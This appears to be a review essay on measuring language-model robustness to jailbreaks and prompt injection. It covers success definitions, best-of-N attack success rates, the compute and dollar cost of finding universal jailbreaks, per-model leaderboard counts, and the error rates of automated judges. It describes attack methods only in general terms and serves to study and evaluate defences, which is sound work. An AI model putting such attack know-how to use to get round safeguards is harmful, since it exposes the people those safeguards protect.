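Attacks are also harder to define. Someone with a copy of a language model can train it further before questioning it. Researchers never allowed this with image classifiers, because an attacker could train the classifier to be inaccurate. Some studies allow it with language models, because the attacker still has to get harmful information out of the model. The worst input is harder to find too, since text can't change in tiny steps as pixels can. Rando and colleagues report that skilled people still find attacks that automated searches miss,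 so a low attack success rate may only mean that the search was weak.

Some of these problems remain even when success is clearly defined. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. Researchers can often check directly whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, for example by sending an email, but the hidden instructions can take any form.

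### When the model only repeats a text

Rando and colleagues object to the simplest definition of a successful attack, which is any input that leads to harmful content, because it includes asking the model to "please repeat" a harmful text. The attacker must already have the text, so the model gives them nothing new. Every model that can copy text would fail by this definition, and a developer could fix this only by making the model worse at quoting. The model would then refuse a moderator who asked it to quote the worst line of a threatening letter.

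One could instead count only the harmful information that the model adds. This excludes plain repetition, but it still counts translating the text or correcting a mistake in it, since both add something. The measure also fails when the repetition itself is harmful. If a company's chatbot repeats a racial slur in public, it hardly matters who typed the slur first. A definition therefore has to specify whether the harm comes from what the attacker learns or from what other people see.

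The simple definition is also too narrow, because replies that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. A model that refuses every request would satisfy the definition, so any test of robustness to jailbreaks needs a second score for how well the model handles ordinary requests.

### Smaller problems with checkable answers

Rando and colleagues, like Mangal and colleagues, describe robustness within a norm bound as necessary but not sufficient. This standard at least allowed researchers to compare methods. Jailbreak research has no such agreed minimum.

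Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that limits on how much an attacker can change an input also helped researchers find faulty experiments. An attacker who can replace the whole picture should always be able to fool a classifier. If an attack failed even without a limit, either the attack was faulty or the defence only made its weaknesses harder to find. This check doesn't work for language models, because automated attacks often fail even when they can use any text.

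They also argue that jailbreak tests mix up what a model should do with whether an attacker can stop it from doing that. Some tests count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure. If a model's developers never trained it to avoid this, it may reproduce the text for anyone who asks. The test then records a lack of robustness, although nobody has overcome a safeguard.

Their solution is to study narrower problems in which success is easy to check.

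| Objective | Example | How to check success |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow ban | The model must not use slurs | Look for the words in the reply |
| A measurable substitute | Make one chosen reply more likely | Calculate the reply's probability |
| A hidden key | The model reveals a key only after a secret input | Compare the reply with the key |

They also recommend testing one type of harm at a time, using open models that don't change between experiments, and comparing results on shared leaderboards.

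The hidden key is the most useful of these ideas because researchers know in advance that a successful input exists. If an attack doesn't find it, they know the search failed, whereas an ordinary chatbot may have no successful input to find. The other two objectives are cruder. A ban on slurs settles the problem of repetition by counting every repeated slur as a failure, even one in a historian's quotation. An attack that makes an agreeable opening more likely may still not produce anything harmful.

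Progress on simplified problems may not make real systems safer, an objection that Schwinn and colleagues discuss. A commercial chatbot has filters on its inputs and outputs and may monitor its users, and a hidden-key test includes none of these defences. People experimenting with real chatbots have also found weaknesses that automated attacks had missed. A hidden-key test can still show which search method is better, but not whether a company should release a chatbot. Rando and colleagues, who also favour well-defined sub-problems, want each paper to state whether it aims to improve practical security or scientific understanding.

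### Success within a number of attempts

Most jailbreak studies test harmful requests directly and limit the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the success rate at N attempts, or ASR@N, as the expected share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts works. This measure counts requests rather than attempts, so ASR@100 treats a request that first succeeds on the 100th attempt the same as one that succeeds on the first.

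The number of replies sampled per request, N, can determine the result of a comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison in which one method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first method had 392 replies to choose from for each request, while the second had one. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

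They then measured how often repeated sampling produces a harmful reply without any attack. They sampled 50 replies from Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, to each of 160 unaltered requests. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. In an earlier study of the same model and requests, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a method that gets 50 attempts should at least beat sending the unaltered request 50 times.

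Rankings can also reverse as N grows. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Feng and colleagues found that one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. Testing thousands of attempts is expensive, so they estimate the result from a smaller number n:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α describes how quickly the share of requests that still fail shrinks as attempts increase. It is estimated from how the successes are spread across requests. Suppose 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts. About 80% will succeed within 1,000 if α is 0.3, but only about 68% if α is 0.1. Predictions of results at 1,000 attempts, made from 100, had an average error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

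The formula assumes that attempts are independent and nobody intervenes, so ASR@1,000 is more relevant to a model that people run on their own computers than to a service that suspends suspicious accounts.

A single success rate also doesn't show which requests succeeded. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) note in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that researchers usually report results for an attack's best settings, although other settings may work on different requests. If one group of settings succeeds on requests 1 to 40 out of 100 and another succeeds on requests 31 to 60, the reported rate is 40%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 60%. A developer who defends only against the reported settings leaves requests 41 to 60 exposed.

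### Pricing an attack

Definitions of robustness based on the attacker's effort began with spam filters, and in 2026 several groups applied the idea to jailbreaks. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures the tokens and elapsed time an attack takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts arithmetic operations, and reports the average number an attack needs to succeed on half the requests. It borrows the idea from cryptography, where the work needed to break a system is a standard measure of its strength.

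One study compared three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family. An attack that computes gradients needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate against the largest version as against the smallest. An attack that uses ready-made templates needed only 2.8 times as much, and still succeeded on 94% of requests within ten steps. Which of two models is more robust can also depend on the attack. Extra safety training on a related model, Qwen3, lowered one attack's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised the gradient attack's from 36% to 67%.

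Counting operations makes very different attacks comparable, but it leaves out human effort and the risk of getting caught. The totals also include the computation for the researchers' automated judge, which an attacker who can read the replies doesn't need.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, try to account for the risk of detection. Each extra call to the model gives its operator another chance to notice the attack, so they give a success that needed K extra calls a score of

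1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²,

where N is the maximum number of calls. Failures score zero. An attack that succeeds at once scores 1, and one that needs every call scores 0.8.

Menon and Cheng's adjusted scores depend on these choices. On Zephyr, a small open model, a method that rewrites its input over 20 rounds succeeded on 60% of requests, and its adjusted score was 48%. On all three models tested, this method's adjusted score was exactly 80% of the original, so every success received the full 20% penalty and the adjustment added no information about how quickly the method worked. The penalty also appears to count each method's calls relative to that method's own maximum. The last call of a method that uses 20 would then receive the same penalty as the last call of one that uses 250, though an operator is more likely to notice 250 calls. Menon and Cheng chose the factor of 0.2 themselves and didn't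 test any detection system.

A price in dollars is easier to interpret. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models on requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one of five such areas. The table gives results from July 2026 for 1,000 randomly assembled candidate jailbreaks and 500 chosen by an expert.

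| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The prices assume the attacker already has the researchers' toolkit, so they are too low for someone who would have to build it, but too high for an expert who has it. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates worked, compared with 6.3% of random ones, so an expert would need about a twelfth as many candidates for each success. Timm and colleagues recommend using the prices to compare models rather than as absolute values.

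### A written policy and a judge

All of these measures require deciding which replies are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the true standard, which might be an expert's reading of a company's written policy, from the judge that researchers use in practice. The judge is usually another language model, and its verdicts are only estimates of what the expert would decide.

The requests also have to violate the policy. In one published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, even unaltered ones were counted as successes 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven was borderline and answering two was allowed.

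Even with good requests, a judge's mistakes can make equally safe models look different. Let α now be the true share of harmful replies, c the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and w the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The reported success rate will on average be

cα + w(1 − α).

Suppose two models each give harmful replies to half the requests. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the reported rate of harmful replies is 60%. If the figures for the second model are 76% and 16%, its reported rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time about both models, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal that its errors caused the difference. Researchers can correct the reported rates if they know how often the judge catches harmful replies and wrongly flags harmless ones for each model, but few measure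 this.

Automated judges can often mistake harmless replies for harmful ones. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn and other researchers collected human labels for 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than guessing. One attack can generate up to 10,000 replies per request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

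These figures probably exaggerate how unreliable judges are in general, because the sample contained only replies that one judge had flagged and left out the many obvious refusals. The researchers also selected 41 requests on which judges are more reliable, which raised average accuracy to 70%. Using only these requests makes comparisons between attacks more trustworthy, but it excludes the kinds of harm that are hardest to recognise.

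Timm and colleagues got better results with a more specific standard. For each of their 360 requests, a language model drafted a list of the details that would make a reply useful to an attacker. A reply counted as harmful only if automated judges found that it complied, was relevant and contained at least half of those details. Their verdicts matched human labels for 89% of 600 replies. The judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies but missed 23.6% of harmful ones.

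Missed replies can push a working jailbreak below the 75% threshold. If those error rates applied throughout, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on only about 69% (0.9 × 76.4% + 0.1 × 2.3%) and wouldn't count as universal. The table above may therefore leave out many jailbreaks that work. The judges also didn't check whether the instructions were accurate, so some of the replies they counted may have been useless.

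The two groups of human labellers used different standards too. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a reply could count as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the steps it gave wouldn't work. Timm and colleagues counted a reply as harmful only if its details were specific enough for an expert to check. A vague attempt to comply could therefore be labelled harmful in one study and harmless in the other, so agreement with human labels means little without the labellers' guidelines.

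### Is the problem harder or only more realistic?

Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their pessimism, including that researchers are finally working on the real problem. Researchers could have limited jailbreaks to adding a fixed length of text, as they once limited pixel changes, but they chose to study realistic attackers. This may well explain why the work is harder, but it doesn't provide a way to measure progress.

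Another argument is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs and doesn't have to determine when they would be correct. Some researchers have tried to detect harmful replies from a model's internal activations before it writes them. Rando and colleagues respond that the same knowledge can take countless forms, and that similar detectors for altered images failed against later attacks.

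A third view is that developers don't need guarantees if several imperfect layers of defence make failure rare enough. Timm and colleagues offer some support for this view, since they attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on layered defences. Rando and colleagues accept that layers protect users, but warn that complex and secret systems are hard for outsiders to examine.

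The last objection is that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement in the worst case. The two models that resisted every candidate in July 2026 may still be vulnerable, because Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be the most effective against well-defended models. Even for the attacks they included, finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random candidates shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of candidates work. An attacker needs only one, and the toolkit can produce more than 100 million candidates, so as many as 300,000 could still work.
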